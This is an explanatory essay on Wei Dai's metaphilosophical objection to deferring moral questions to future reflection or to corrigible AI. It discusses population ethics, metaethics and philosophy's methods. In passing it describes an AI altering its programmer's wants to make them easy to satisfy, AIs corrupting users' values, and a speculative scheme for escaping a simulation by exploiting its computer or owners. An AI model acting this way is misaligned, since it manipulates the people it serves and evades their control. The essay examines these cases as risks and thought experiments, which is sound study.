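# Metaphilosophical uncertainty as an objection to leaving moral questions to future reflection

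## What it means to leave a moral question for later

Metaphilosophy is the study of what philosophy is, how it makes progress and what counts as doing it well. Metaphilosophical uncertainty means not knowing which ways of doing philosophy are reliable, or whether any of them is correct. This uncertainty matters for artificial intelligence because many plans for advanced AI rely on deferral, which means leaving a hard moral question open now so that wiser people, or AI systems that do what people want, can answer it after further reflection. The most persistent critic of such plans is Wei Dai, a computer engineer.

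Suppose humanity can send machines to empty star systems, turn the planets there into computers, and use them to run simulated minds that are all happy. Whether it should fill those systems with such minds is the kind of question that people propose to defer.

Population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy about how many people should exist and how well off they should be, has no agreed answer. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog describes one disagreement in *For A Deep Reflection*. Totalism measures a population by its total welfare. Critical-level views count only welfare above some threshold and subtract for every life below it. Suppose one star system can run either a trillion minds with a welfare of 1 each, or ten billion minds with a welfare of 50 each. Totalism favours the larger population, by a trillion to 500 billion. But if the critical level is 2, the larger population is worth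 minus a trillion, which is worse than an empty star system, and the smaller one is worth plus 480 billion. William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought, has been developing another view, which he discussed with the interviewer Rob Wiblin in February 2026. On this view variety has value in itself, so each further copy of the same happy life adds less than the one before. All of these comparisons also assume that simulated minds can feel.

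The choice may also be impossible to undo. Nobody could practically recall probes travelling near the speed of light, and once the minds exist, switching them off is a moral question of its own.

*Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects interviews in which MacAskill argues for waiting in such cases. He points out that Aristotle was brilliant and morally serious but still thought slavery was justified, so people today probably hold some view that is just as bad. Settlers who left a few centuries ago might have taken slavery with them.

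### Four forms of deferral

In the last chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes one version, which he calls "philosophy with a deadline". He argues that a discovery is valuable only because we get the answer sooner than we otherwise would, and that for most of philosophy, getting it sooner hardly matters. According to the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 29*, he also thinks later people or machines will probably be better equipped for such questions. Bostrom therefore suggests postponing some of the eternal questions "for a little while" and working on the chance that competent successors will exist at all. Those successors would reflect on questions such as what to do with the stars, once humanity has survived the arrival of machines much smarter than people.

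Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, had proposed something more mechanical in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, so giving him box A would not give him what he wants. Coherent extrapolated volition extends this idea to everyone. An AI should act on "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", were closer to the people we wish we were, and had grown up further together. It would act only where different people's extrapolated wishes agree. The AI would predict these wishes from its knowledge of human minds before acting on the world, without anyone actually doing the reflecting. Yudkowsky wanted a young AI to stop and call a programmer if its predictions were too scattered or contradictory. He also meant the procedure as a starting point, which the extrapolated wishes could rewrite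 or replace. Whether to fill the star systems would then depend on whether the AI predicts that a wiser humanity would coherently want them filled.

In the Long Reflection, by contrast, real people do the thinking, over a very long time. Its main proponents are Toby Ord and MacAskill, two philosophers who helped found the effective altruism movement. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord makes it the second of three steps. Humanity first reaches existential security, a condition in which the risk of extinction or permanent ruin is low and stays low. It then reflects on which future would be best, and only after that tries to achieve it. Ord guesses that the reflection would take centuries or more. MacAskill has talked of perhaps ten billion people debating for 10,000 years, and elsewhere of a million years. These periods are less extreme when compared with the time available. In a comment on Dai's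 essay *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Ord says that reflection could last up to millions of years before the delay used up an appreciable fraction of the future.

Ordinary life would go on during the reflection, and people could act before it finished. Ord asks only that they be confident in the broad shape of what they are aiming at before each irreversible step, such as sending out the probes. AI systems could contribute arguments, or even new kinds of moral experience, but MacAskill wants people to keep the final judgement, at least at first. He says that telling very smart AIs to work out what is right and then do it would be "quite a reckless thing to do". People disagree about whether the reflection should come before or after anyone builds such AIs. MacAskill's more recent *Viatopia* (Forethought, 2026) treats the Long Reflection as one candidate for a more general kind of halfway stage,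 from which society could find its way to a near-best future even if nobody yet knows what that future looks like.

The most modest version is the closest to what AI companies might build. Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI models on human feedback, told the podcast AXRP (2021) that an AI is intent aligned if it "is trying to do what you want it to do". An AI that buys apples because it believes its operator wants them is aligned in this sense even if the operator wanted pears, and an aligned AI can also make moral mistakes. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), Christiano separated intent alignment from other problems such as "solving philosophy". He also wants AI to be corrigible, which roughly means disposed to accept correction and to keep its overseers informed and in charge. In *Corrigibility*, he writes that such an AI would help him find and fix mistakes in the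 AI itself, make better decisions and clarify his own preferences, among other things.

Here the operator does the reflecting and the AI assists. If the operator asked about the star systems, the AI would present the arguments from population ethics and warn that the step is permanent, and the operator would then decide. The operator could think for an afternoon or for decades, and an AI with only these properties would help in either case.

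Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, would go further and transfer most high-stakes decisions to AI systems, which would then do both the reflecting and the deciding. This is close to what MacAskill called reckless, but Bentham's Bulldog would first require the systems to pass a long list of tests, which include showing that they are aligned, good at philosophy and willing to change their values in response to argument.

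### The metaethics behind it

What the later thinkers would be looking for depends on metaethics, the study of what moral claims are about and whether they can be true. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone's attitudes are. If filling the star systems is wrong, a realist would say, it would still be wrong if everyone approved. Anti-realists deny that there are such truths.

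Anti-realists can still hold that people are sometimes wrong about what is good for them. Under idealised subjectivism, for example, what is good for a person or group is what they would value after ideal reflection, which may differ from what they value now. In the standard account of such reflection, from the political philosopher John Rawls, people adjust their principles and their judgements about cases until these fit together, a state he called reflective equilibrium. Someone might start with the principle that more happiness is always better, then imagine a galaxy that holds nothing except one pleasant afternoon, copied a trillion times. If that seems worthless to them, they have to revise either the principle or the judgement.

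In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky describes setting an AI's values in these terms. He says the AI should consider the possible reflective equilibria of the whole human species and look for what has the most coherent support among them, and that its builders should not impress their own values on it.

A view along these lines is common among AI alignment researchers, who work on getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend. Part of this view is that no moral truth would persuade every possible mind. A mind is a physical system, and for any argument, however good, someone could in principle build a system that takes in the argument and does something else. A superintelligent machine that wants only paperclips would not stop wanting them because it thought harder. This is why alignment researchers do not expect intelligence alone to make an AI good.

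The other part is that people can still be mistaken about their own values. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants to kill a man called Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. In fact Fred hates Steve, and the talk of protecting others is a rationalisation. Fred also believes that hatred is never a reason to kill, and if his hatred faded he would be horrified at what he had wanted. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is no part of Fred's volition. The correction comes from Fred's own beliefs and feelings, and the argument doesn't rely on any moral fact independent of him.

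It is hard to say how common this combined view is, and in which variants, because the evidence is mostly forum discussion, such as the replies to Dai's essay. One reader, a self-described anti-realist, writes that they would call the values they'd reach through a reflection they endorse their "true values", and that if the process is underspecified, they get to specify it. Another reader calls it common wisdom in that community that an arbitrary mind raised to superintelligence won't necessarily be ethical.

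Yudkowsky's position differs from idealised subjectivism, though summaries often miss this. The two were close in 2004, when he wrote that all he could do was take the reply he would give if he knew more and thought faster, and call that the right answer. His view had changed by 2008, when he wrote a series of essays on metaethics. Ord suggested at the time that for Yudkowsky "I should do X" means "I would try to do X if I were fully informed". Yudkowsky replied in *Morality as Fixed Computation* (2008) that this was not quite what he meant, and gave the example of an AI told to do what its programmer wants. Such an AI might find it easiest to alter the programmer to want something that is easy to provide. If "right" simply meant whatever the programmer ends up wanting, the AI would have done nothing wrong.

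Yudkowsky holds that moral words refer to something fixed. He compares a person to a calculator. A calculator that adds 2 and 3 is answering "what is 2 plus 3?", and it can get that wrong. If its question were "what will I display?", it could never be wrong. Similarly, "what is right?" names a particular, very complicated question about things like happiness, fairness and freedom, which human nature leads people to ask. A pill that made everyone love murder would change the people but not the answer. Not every mind cares about the answer, though. The paperclip machine could know what is right and go on making paperclips, without any error of logic or fact. This view is realist in that moral claims are true or false regardless of what anyone now thinks of them. It is anti-realist in that nothing outside human concerns makes this the question every mind ought to ask. For Yudkowsky, people find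 out the answer by reflecting, but their reflection doesn't make it true.

Deferral suits people with nearly any metaethical view, which is a large part of its appeal. *Reading List Preview* (2022) quotes Ord's goal for the Long Reflection, which is to find the true answer, "if truth is applicable to moral questions". Failing that, the goal is the answer people would converge on under ideal reflection or, if they would not converge, the best conciliation between the remaining views. Waiting gives realists time for an inquiry like that of physics, and gives anti-realists time to find out what they really care about before anyone takes an irreversible step based on a mistaken idea of it. Yudkowsky allowed for both views in 2004. He held that if some chain of moral logic would convince any human who listened with an open mind, extrapolating human volition would find it, though he thought it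 quite unlikely that a grand unifying theory existed. MacAskill has realist sympathies, but if very well-informed people with vast amounts of time failed to agree, he would grow more suspicious of the idea that there is a fact of the matter.

Bentham's Bulldog makes the same case for AI systems that reflect on people's behalf. If there are moral truths, such systems would have a good chance of finding them. If there are none, the systems could act on a compromise that weights each theory by the share of humans who would accept it after ideal reflection. For the star systems, that might mean giving totalists half the weight and splitting the rest between critical-level theorists and those who see no benefit in creating happy people.

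All of this assumes that reflection improves judgement, whatever judgement is about. Bentham's Bulldog defends the assumption by arguing that anyone who doubts that more reflection would help should want less of it than people do now, since today's amount is unlikely to be exactly right. This is persuasive about the amount of reflection but barely addresses its quality, and a thousand years of bad reasoning could easily leave people worse off than an afternoon of it.

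Dai objects that every way of deferring a moral question leaves it to someone who must be able to reason well about philosophy, whether a later generation, an AI predicting humanity's wishes, or an operator with a helpful machine. Nobody can yet say what reasoning well about philosophy is, so nobody knows how to make sure that the later answer will be better than today's.

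## What philosophy is, and what it would mean to understand it

Dai's objection relies on a view of what philosophy is, and he has tried several times to work one out. He began with *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* (2010), which asks, among other things, how anyone could program an AI to do philosophy. He thought the builders of a safe and very powerful AI would have to answer most of philosophy's open questions themselves, or understand philosophy well enough to build a machine that could. He wasn't optimistic about either within a few decades. Understanding philosophy seemed to him slightly easier, or at least fewer people had tried it.

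Philosophy sometimes makes progress, so there is something to understand about how it works. Dai's example is probability, which people once had no concept of. Studying gambles gave them the idea of expected value, and later thinkers treated probabilities as degrees of belief, found a rule for updating them on evidence, and built a theory of rational choice on top. More recently, people have found reasons to think this theory is wrong or incomplete, which Dai also counts as progress. He finds all this progress rather surprising, since it is hard to see how being able to question the foundations of probability would have helped our foraging and farming ancestors. A highly intelligent machine could lack that ability. Dai imagines an ideal reasoner that starts from a fixed set of probabilities and updates them perfectly on all the evidence it gets. If its starting probabilities were mistaken,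 it could never realise this.

### Questions with no established method

In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), Dai gives several overlapping descriptions of philosophy. He starts from the idea that philosophy is what people do with questions that confuse them or that they have no established method for answering. For example, there is an established method for checking whether 7,919 is prime, but not for deciding whether a trillion mildly happy minds are better than ten billion very happy ones.

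This description helps to explain philosophy's reputation for getting nowhere. Readers of the 2010 essay pointed out that once a question gets a definite answer, it usually moves to mathematics or a science, which leaves philosophy with the unanswered ones. Physics, for example, was once natural philosophy, and economics grew out of moral philosophy.

Dai also describes philosophy as a way of handling distributional shift, a change from the situations in which a judgement or system was formed to unfamiliar ones. People formed their sense of what they owe to others by living among other people, and now have to decide whether it extends to insects or learning algorithms. Dai wrote in 2019 that machine-learning systems extrapolate to unfamiliar cases in an essentially random way. Humans sometimes notice that a case is unfamiliar, feel confused, and stop to think. Dai believes philosophical reasoning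 can then extend their judgement in a principled or even correct way.

One reader replied that confusion needs no special explanation. If a coin lands heads a thousand times and then lands tails, anyone who reasons by probabilities will become less sure about the coin and look for more evidence. This explains well how we notice that something is off, but it explains less well what happens next, because the person watching the coin already knows which possibilities to assign probabilities to, and someone wondering about the moral status of an algorithm often doesn't.

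The other descriptions follow from these. If philosophy applies wherever we have no other method, it may be a fully general way of solving problems, though a very slow one. Dai's only argument that it is fully general is that there seems to be no reason to doubt it, which is weak. The claim that it is slow is easier to defend, since some philosophical problems have lasted for thousands of years. Because philosophy is slow, Dai thinks it is better used on methods than on single problems. Philosophers did much more for science by working out how to do science than by trying to settle scientific questions one at a time, and Dai would like them to do the same for philosophy.

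### Debates that may never end

Dai calls philosophy "the opposite of math", at least in one respect. Someone who doubts a theorem can ask for the proof and check each step. Finding a proof may take centuries, but checking one is comparatively quick. Dai compares mathematical disputes to NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly once someone has found them, though he allows a couple of extra rounds for people to find and repair flaws in the proof.

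Other problems need more rounds of argument. Suppose a claim is true only if someone can make a case for it that survives every possible objection. Checking the claim then means considering the objections as well as the case. If each objection can have an answer, and each answer a further objection, theorists expect the problem to get harder with every exchange. Dai suggests that no fixed number of exchanges may be enough for philosophy as a whole. This is only an analogy, since nobody has defined philosophical problems precisely enough to classify them this way.

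The choice about the star systems involves both kinds of dispute. Once people have fixed a critical level, subtraction settles what each population is worth, but they dispute whether there is a critical level at all. One of Dai's readers proposed calling philosophy "weakly verifiable argumentation" for this reason. Mathematicians have agreed on a small number of permitted steps. Philosophers haven't, so a new argument may challenge any step, and another may refute that argument. Once people agree on axioms and a precise question, the problem becomes a mathematical one.

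### A machine that can always revise its answer

Dai's most exact comparison comes from the theory of computation. On the usual model, a program gives an answer by printing it and stopping. Schmidhuber's *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000) describes a General Turing Machine, which can edit what it has already written and need never stop. Its answer is the string x that its output converges to, meaning that for every n, there is some time after which the first n symbols of the output match those of x and never change again. Nobody has to be able to calculate when that time comes. *The Rise and Fall of the Church-Turing Thesis* traces the idea to earlier work by Mark Gold and Hilary Putnam.

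Such a machine can do something no ordinary program can. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can report in a finite time, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Schmidhuber's machine writes "no", then runs the given program one step at a time and changes the "no" to "yes" if the program stops.

Suppose we give the machine three programs. One stops after 5 steps, one stops after a billion steps, and one runs forever. The machine begins with "no" for all three, and at step 5 it corrects the first answer to "yes". At step 1,000 the other two answers are still "no", and one of them is wrong. At step one billion the machine corrects that answer, and from then on all three are right. But someone looking at the remaining "no" can't tell that it is final. Waiting longer doesn't help, because no program can calculate, for every case, how long to wait.

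In this example, a "yes" is at least certain. Suppose the machine instead counts how many of a hundred programs stop. The count could change up to a hundred times, and unless it reaches a hundred, nobody can tell whether it is final. This is closer to what Dai has in mind. Philosophers keep changing their minds, or their degrees of confidence, as new arguments arrive, and they never know whether they have reached the correct answer. Even if the members of a Long Reflection had agreed about the star systems for ten thousand years, they could not be sure that the agreement would last another century.

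The comparison assumes that philosophy converges. Dai writes that if a General Turing Machine solves a problem, we know it will eventually reach the right answer. But such a machine may not solve the problem, since its output can flip between 0 and 1 forever. Schmidhuber proved that no General Turing Machine can determine, for every program, whether the program's output will settle, even if the machine can revise its verdict any number of times.

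Suppose a machine U could always end on the correct verdict about whether a program's output settles. Someone could then write a program that runs U on the program itself, keeps its output fixed while U's current verdict is "never settles", and keeps changing it while the verdict is "settles". The program would do the opposite of whatever verdict U ended on, so U can't exist. This means that a process being open to revision is no reason to expect it to settle on an answer. It doesn't show that philosophy fails to converge, since people can often tell whether a particular program will settle.

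Philosophy would also have to converge on the truth. The halting machine ends up right because it writes "yes" only when the program has stopped. Philosophers might agree because of fashion, or because the dissenters gave up. Agreement between very different reasoners would be better evidence of truth, and Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, wants to use agreement between AI systems this way. But he grants that the ideal Kantian and the ideal utilitarian might be equally good philosophers and never agree.

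### What it would mean to solve metaphilosophy

Dai asks what we would do if a machine of this kind were our only way of solving some very important problems. We'd try to work out how it operates, which Dai calls "solving metaphilosophy", so that we could copy it. If we couldn't, we'd put many layers of protection around it.

In the comments on *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, a reader asked how anyone would know that they had understood philosophy. Dai replied that he imagines understanding what people do, or should do, when they do philosophy. That understanding would be at least as good as our current understanding of what it is to do mathematics or science.

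Solving metaphilosophy is less ambitious than it sounds. For mathematics, logic and set theory define what counts as a proof so exactly that a computer can check one. For science, Dai points to Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that considers every computer program that could have produced the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. No real computer can carry it out in full, and Dai thinks both formalisations are very far from perfect. Neither provides a list of true theorems or correct theories. Similarly, a solved metaphilosophy might leave population ethics open, but people could tell a good argument about it from a bad one and check whether an AI was reasoning well.

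The reader had suggested a more practical approach of building better and better models of philosophical reasoning, testing them against human reasoning that had not been used to build them, and acting once the models agreed that an action was acceptable. Dai thought this much riskier, because all the models might fail on a class of problems that nobody had noticed and so nobody would test for.

Another objection is that metaphilosophy may be no easier than philosophy. We would doubt someone who offered to work on metamathematics but couldn't understand mathematics. A different reader expected any solution to come from progress on many particular problems, as philosophers found techniques that worked across them. Dai answered that a general class of problems can be easier to understand than one member of it. Programmers who give an AI a good decision theory don't need to understand each decision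 it will face. That is true, but the history of probability in Dai's earlier essay gives the objectors a little support, because the general theory came after a lot of work on particular gambles.

Dai wrote in 2019 that he didn't think anyone would solve metaphilosophy before someone built an AI with general human abilities, and that working on it had a small chance of a large benefit. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, he has since guessed that solving it may take at least several decades, judging by metaethics and the philosophy of mathematics.

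### Rival accounts and a stopped clock

Other people describe philosophy differently, and some of their descriptions would make the problem smaller. A well-known case is a useful test of these descriptions. A woman looks at a clock that reads 3 o'clock, and it is 3 o'clock. Unknown to her, the clock stopped exactly 48 hours earlier. Her belief is true and she has good reason for it, but the standard verdict is that she doesn't know what time it is. Philosophers had long taken knowledge to be justified true belief (for 2,300 years, according to one of Dai's readers, though that figure is probably too high). Most of them gave up this view after Edmund Gettier published cases like this one in 1963.

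Timothy Williamson, a philosopher and logician at Oxford, thinks that philosophy is a science, though, like mathematics, not a natural science. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026) collects his main claims. He holds that philosophy differs from other sciences no more than they differ from each other, and that it advances through the small contributions of thousands of researchers. He also holds that someone who studies knowledge studies knowledge itself, as an ornithologist studies birds and not the word "bird".

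Williamson (2025), in *Reflecting on One's Own Philosophical Practice*, argues that judging the stopped-clock case takes no special faculty of intuition. The verdict is a conditional: if someone were in that position, she would not know the time. People make such judgements constantly, for instance that there would have been a mess if they had dropped the soup. Williamson has also staged a real case, telling an audience that he wasn't using PowerPoint because the only time he had tried it was a disaster, and later revealing that he had never used it. His listeners had believed, truly and with good reason, that he had never given a successful PowerPoint presentation, but they hadn't known it, because their belief rested on a lie. He thinks the imagined case is equally good evidence.

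His view fits the refutation very well, because someone refuted a theory by finding a counterexample. It fits the aftermath less well, because philosophers have proposed many replacements and agreed on none. Williamson himself takes knowledge as the starting point and doesn't try to build it out of belief. *Must Do "Must Do Better" Better* (2025), a talk by a critic of his method, lists his standards for good philosophy, which include precision, formal models that make testable predictions, and attention to neighbouring disciplines. Not all philosophers accept his picture of the field. Leiter Reports' *Williamson vs. Thomasson* (2026) contrasts him with Amie Thomasson, a leading defender of "deflationary" metaphysics, which roughly treats questions about what exists as far less deep than they look.

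If Williamson is right, Dai has less reason to worry. AI systems that could automate the natural and formal sciences could also automate philosophy, because its methods overlap with those of the sciences and many copies of these systems could work on small problems in parallel. Philosophy might then keep pace with science. The writer who makes this argument still thinks Dai is more likely to be right.

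Dai replies that Williamson's view of philosophy as one more science doesn't explain why we understand philosophy's nature so much less well than that of other sciences, or why formal theories have helped people and AI systems so much more in mathematics and natural science. Williamson could answer that the sciences vary greatly in how formal they are, and that much of biology does without formal theories. But biologists can run an experiment when they disagree. Gettier's cases counted against one theory of knowledge in a similar way, but nothing so far has counted that way in favour of another.

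Another of Dai's readers holds that philosophy's job is to ask questions and to "slice a small manageable piece" off a big one for some science to work on. Philosophy is not good at answering questions, on this view. Ruthenis's prize-winning essay *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom* develops a similar idea more carefully. Ruthenis thinks philosophical reasoning looks for assumptions that divide some part of reality into pieces that people can study separately. For example, a physicist needs no training in psychology because earlier thinkers found a good way to separate the two subjects.

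Ruthenis borrows from the AI researcher John Wentworth a formal account of what makes a concept good. "Tree" is a good concept if there is a general description of trees such that, once you know it, the details of one tree tell you almost nothing more about the others. If specialists keep disagreeing about the right concepts, as Ruthenis thinks they do in psychology, probably nobody has found them yet.

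This account explains a good deal about the clock example. The question of how people come to hold beliefs has gone to psychology, and the question of how evidence should change those beliefs has gone largely to probability theory. The question of what the woman lacks has stayed in philosophy, and the continued disagreement about it suggests that nobody has divided it well. But philosophers also answer some questions themselves. They concluded, without help from any science, that justified true belief is not enough for knowledge.

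The slicing view gives mixed support to deferral. A later science might take over the question of whether simulated minds can feel. It is much harder to think of one that could take over the question of whether welfare has a critical level. If none ever does, future people may inherit a sharper version of that question and still have to answer it.

Connor Leahy made a more basic complaint in a comment on Dai's *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023). Dai had written that his interest moved from science to the philosophy of science, then to probability, decision theory and finally metaphilosophy, and that all roads seem to lead there. Leahy replied that the concept is "so hopelessly broad" that anyone who thinks hard enough about any problem will reach it by definition, and that a category containing everything is usually a sign of confusion. He also argued that people are very bad at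 long chains of abstract reasoning without regular contact with reality. He was building an AI company at the time and expected to learn more philosophy that way than by thinking hard in isolation.

Leahy has a point that Dai's first description of philosophy is broad. It defines philosophy by the absence of a method, and problems can lack a method for many reasons. Starting a new kind of business would count as philosophy. But a broad concept can still have a good theory. Computation is also very broad, and Leahy cites it as a case where people found correct ways of thinking. He suspects that there are none for philosophy, and Dai agrees that this is possible.

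The demand for contact with reality doesn't fit the example of the stopped clock. Someone who relies on a stopped clock will soon be late for something, so lucky guesses do have bad consequences in the long run. But people could see that the woman didn't know the time without observing any such consequences, and a real stopped clock would have added nothing to the imagined one. When Dai asked which philosophical questions a company would clarify, and who had managed this before, Leahy answered that people normally learn through regular feedback and that the exceptions deserve suspicion. That may be right for questions about institutions or human motives. Feedback helps little with the question about the star systems, because people could fill them with a trillion minds, measure how happy each one was, and still disagree about whether they should have done it.

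## The argument from philosophical difficulty

If no measurement can settle whether to fill the star systems, an obedient AI could help people make an enormous mistake. Dai turned this worry into an explicit argument in February 2019. *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* began as a comment on someone else's list of reasons to work on AI safety, which had left out the one he had been pressing for years. In steps, it goes like this:

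1. A good long-term future depends on right answers to many hard philosophical questions.
2. People can't answer those questions now.
3. Every known route to the answers is itself hard, and something is likely to go wrong along the way.
4. So AI development may go badly even if AI systems do as people tell them.

Dai grants for the sake of argument that everything else about the AI goes well, but he sees a danger in people not knowing what to ask for. When a reader asked whether AI was really the source of the problem, Dai answered that the source is human, because people judge badly in very unfamiliar situations, especially on moral questions, and progress keeps producing such situations. He thinks that without AI, moral thinking would have a better chance of keeping up with technology, but he would still be quite concerned.

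The questions include moral status (which beings matter for their own sake), population ethics, metaethics, and decision theory (what makes a choice rational, for instance when someone else can predict it). Dai's *Problems I've tried to legibilize* (2025) adds probability theory and metaphilosophy, among others.

The question of moral status illustrates the argument. Suppose an operator tells an AI to fill one star system with ten billion simulated minds, each designed to have a welfare of 50. A totalist would count 500 billion units of welfare if such minds can feel, and zero if they can't. The minds might behave identically in both cases and report that they were delighted with their lives. Even if the AI followed its instructions perfectly, nobody looking at the result could tell whether the star system had been wasted.

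Few people who work on these questions would say that anyone has answered them. Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who moved into AI safety, agrees with Dai that they are very important and calls them "very intractable". According to *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence*, every proposed solution in metaethics rests on flawed or inconclusive arguments. The argument's more contested claims are that a good future needs these answers and that every route to them is so hard.

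### Five routes

Dai lists five ways in which AI could still go right. He had described three of them in *Three Approaches to “Friendliness”* (2013), and other people thought of the two that involve a long reflection and corrigible AIs. The list in the 2019 post is as follows:

1. People settle every important philosophical question in advance and build the answers into the AI.
2. People solve metaphilosophy, so that they understand philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning, and program that into the AI, which can then solve philosophical problems on its own.
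3. People program the AI to learn philosophical reasoning from humans, or to use simulations of humans to solve philosophical problems.
4. Everyone coordinates to stop technological progress some time after AI but before space colonisation. Humans, maybe with help from AIs, then spend thousands or millions of years solving philosophical problems.
5. People make AIs corrigible to their users. Some users care about getting philosophy right, and their AIs keep them safe and get them a "fair share" of the universe until someone solves the problems. Enough users care for the future to turn out mostly good, and ignorance of philosophy causes no disaster in the meantime.

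Solving everything in advance looks close to hopeless because philosophy progresses so slowly. As Dai pointed out in 2013, the builders would also have to anticipate every philosophical problem the AI might meet until the end of the universe. They can foresee some of these, such as how to think about agents that can copy themselves, but they can't check for the ones they have missed.

In 2013 Dai still thought that solving metaphilosophy might be the most promising route, since few people had tried it. But nobody had made visible progress or found a clear hint of how to begin.

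If the AI relies on human thinkers, its builders don't need to understand philosophy, but it is hard to test or debug something you don't understand. In the designs Dai considered that use simulated philosophers, the AI would have to become extremely powerful before it could run the simulations, so nobody could safely test the arrangement beforehand. It was also unclear why such an AI wouldn't cause a disaster before it had any philosophical answers. One reader suggested that people develop the simulations themselves, test them in the usual way, and only then hand them over to an AI. Dai had once favoured waiting for such simulations, but had come to think that cruder AI modelled on the brain would probably arrive first.

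An AI could instead learn philosophy from examples. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, Dai divides philosophical reasoning into proposing new arguments, evaluating arguments, and changing in response to past arguments, which alters how people do the first two. A machine could perhaps learn to evaluate arguments by copying human judgments, and its builders could then search for the arguments it rates highest. But there are few examples of people coming up with new arguments, and the changes happen inside people's heads, where training data can't capture them. Dai doesn't see how anyone could be confident that leaving out these two activities would be harmless, especially in the long run. For example, a system trained on the judgments of philosophers in 1960 might still give high ratings to clever defences of the view that knowledge is justified true belief, despite the counterexamples Gettier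 published in 1963.

A long pause avoids these technical problems because people would do the philosophy themselves. It is politically difficult, though, because everyone able to build the relevant technology would have to hold back. Dai thinks it fairly likely that the philosophy would take at least a hundred years, and he doesn't think a century is very different strategically from a million years.

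The route through corrigible AIs needs no worldwide agreement, but it does need several other things to go right together. Dai mainly doubts whether AIs could keep their users safe, since an AI might corrupt its user's values by accident and other people's AIs might do so on purpose. A reader also objected that if everyone decides what happens to their own share of the universe, everyone might be horrified at what somebody else is doing.

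Only one of these five routes needs to succeed. If each had a 20% chance of working and the chances were independent, at least one would work about 67% of the time. Dai's conclusion that something will probably go wrong on all of them therefore depends on the failures being correlated, and to a large extent they probably would be. He blames competitive pressure and the difficulty of coordination, among other things. A race between AI developers would leave too little time to solve philosophy or metaphilosophy, or to test an AI that imitates philosophers, and it would make a worldwide halt very unlikely. In that case, the chance that at least one route works may be barely higher than the chance that the best one does.

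### Would a pretty good future be enough?

A reader called William_S questioned whether a good future requires so much philosophy, suggesting that it might be fairly easy to solve philosophical problems well enough for a pretty good future, but very hard or impossible to solve them well enough for an optimal one. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025), by MacAskill and his Forethought colleague Fin Moorhouse, describes a future of the first kind, which they call a common-sense utopia. In it, a hundred billion people are alive at any time, on Earth or beyond it if they choose, and all are wonderfully happy. It seems possible to achieve this without ever deciding whether welfare has a critical level.

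Dai replied that there was a significant chance of getting lucky in this way, but that anyone trying to minimise the risk of catastrophe shouldn't count on it. One of his reasons came from his earlier essay *Beyond Astronomical Waste* (2018), which suggests that much more could be at stake than the resources of this universe. "Astronomical waste" is Bostrom's term for the value that humanity loses while those resources go unused.

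His idea is that our universe may be a simulation running inside a much larger or richer one. If so, our descendants might be able to influence the larger universe by exploiting a flaw in the computer that runs the simulation, or in the psychology of its owners. The owners might also let them out from kindness, or because they wanted someone to talk to. The good our descendants could do there might be far greater than anything possible here.

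Getting this right would take a lot of philosophy. People could fail to think of the possibility, miscalculate the value of trying, misjudge the worth of strange things in other universes, or choose the wrong way of exerting influence. Dai thinks people can't learn the answers to most of these questions from experience, so a society could make such a mistake and never find out. He therefore wants AI systems whose philosophical competence grows with their other abilities, so that they can correct their users' errors rather than merely defer to them.

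This reason to worry is very speculative because it depends on there being richer universes that contain ours, which Dai derives from the physicist Max Tegmark's hypothesis that every mathematical structure exists. It also resembles Pascal's mugging, a puzzle in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises a reward so vast that even a tiny chance of getting it seems to justify paying. Dai isn't sure whether his argument makes the same mistake. He says he is only recommending getting into a position where people can work out the right thing to do, not the equivalent of paying the mugger. That's a fair reply, but it means the argument supports keeping options open more than it supports any particular use of them.

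Dai attributes the concern to "the total utilitarian in me", and people with other moral views have less reason to share it. A civilisation that stays small misses nearly all possible value if value grows in proportion to the number of happy lives, but it may miss much less if variety has value in itself. So whether William_S's objection succeeds depends partly on population ethics, one of the questions that nobody can answer.

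MacAskill and Moorhouse make the size of the loss more precise. On their scale, one future is twice as good as another if a 50–50 gamble between the better future and extinction in a few hundred years is as good as getting the other for certain. So if you would rather have the common-sense utopia for certain than a 10% chance of the best future humanity could feasibly reach and a 90% chance of extinction, you must think the common-sense utopia is worth more than a tenth of that best future. Their *No Easy Eutopia* calls a future mostly great if it has at least half the value of a best feasible one, and they argue that society could fall short of this in many ways, some of them subtle. In a later discussion thread, Moorhouse warned against picturing a future with a tiny fraction of the best possible value as barren, since our own world with all the harm and pain removed might be such a future.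 Someone could accept their whole argument and still be content with the common-sense utopia.

They also don't think a narrow target is necessarily hard to hit. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the next essay in the series, points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aeroplanes are common because engineers aimed at flight. But engineers could test whether a design flew. If Dai is right that philosophy offers no comparable test, people could aim at a near-best future for a very long time without knowing whether they were getting closer.

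Even an AI with modest goals would have to answer some philosophical questions. In the discussion of Dai's 2013 essay, a reader called cousin_it said he would be happy with an AI that made people on Earth better off and left the rest of the universe for later. Dai asked how such an AI would prevent, among other things, "private hell simulations", in which someone runs simulated minds to torment them. Cousin_it concluded that the AI would need power over people, though not over the whole universe. The AI would then have to know which simulations contain a victim, which again raises the question of moral status.

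### Taking the next steps well

In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at the AI company Anthropic, accepts that a good future probably needs right answers about consciousness, decision theory, metaethics and which beings matter. He denies that people need to solve these questions now or "meta-solve" them, that is, be confident about what a solution looks like or what procedure would produce one. He thinks people need to take the next few steps well, and that they have never known the full path. In his view, some alignment researchers have confused making AI safe with "solving the whole future ahead of time, albeit indirectly".

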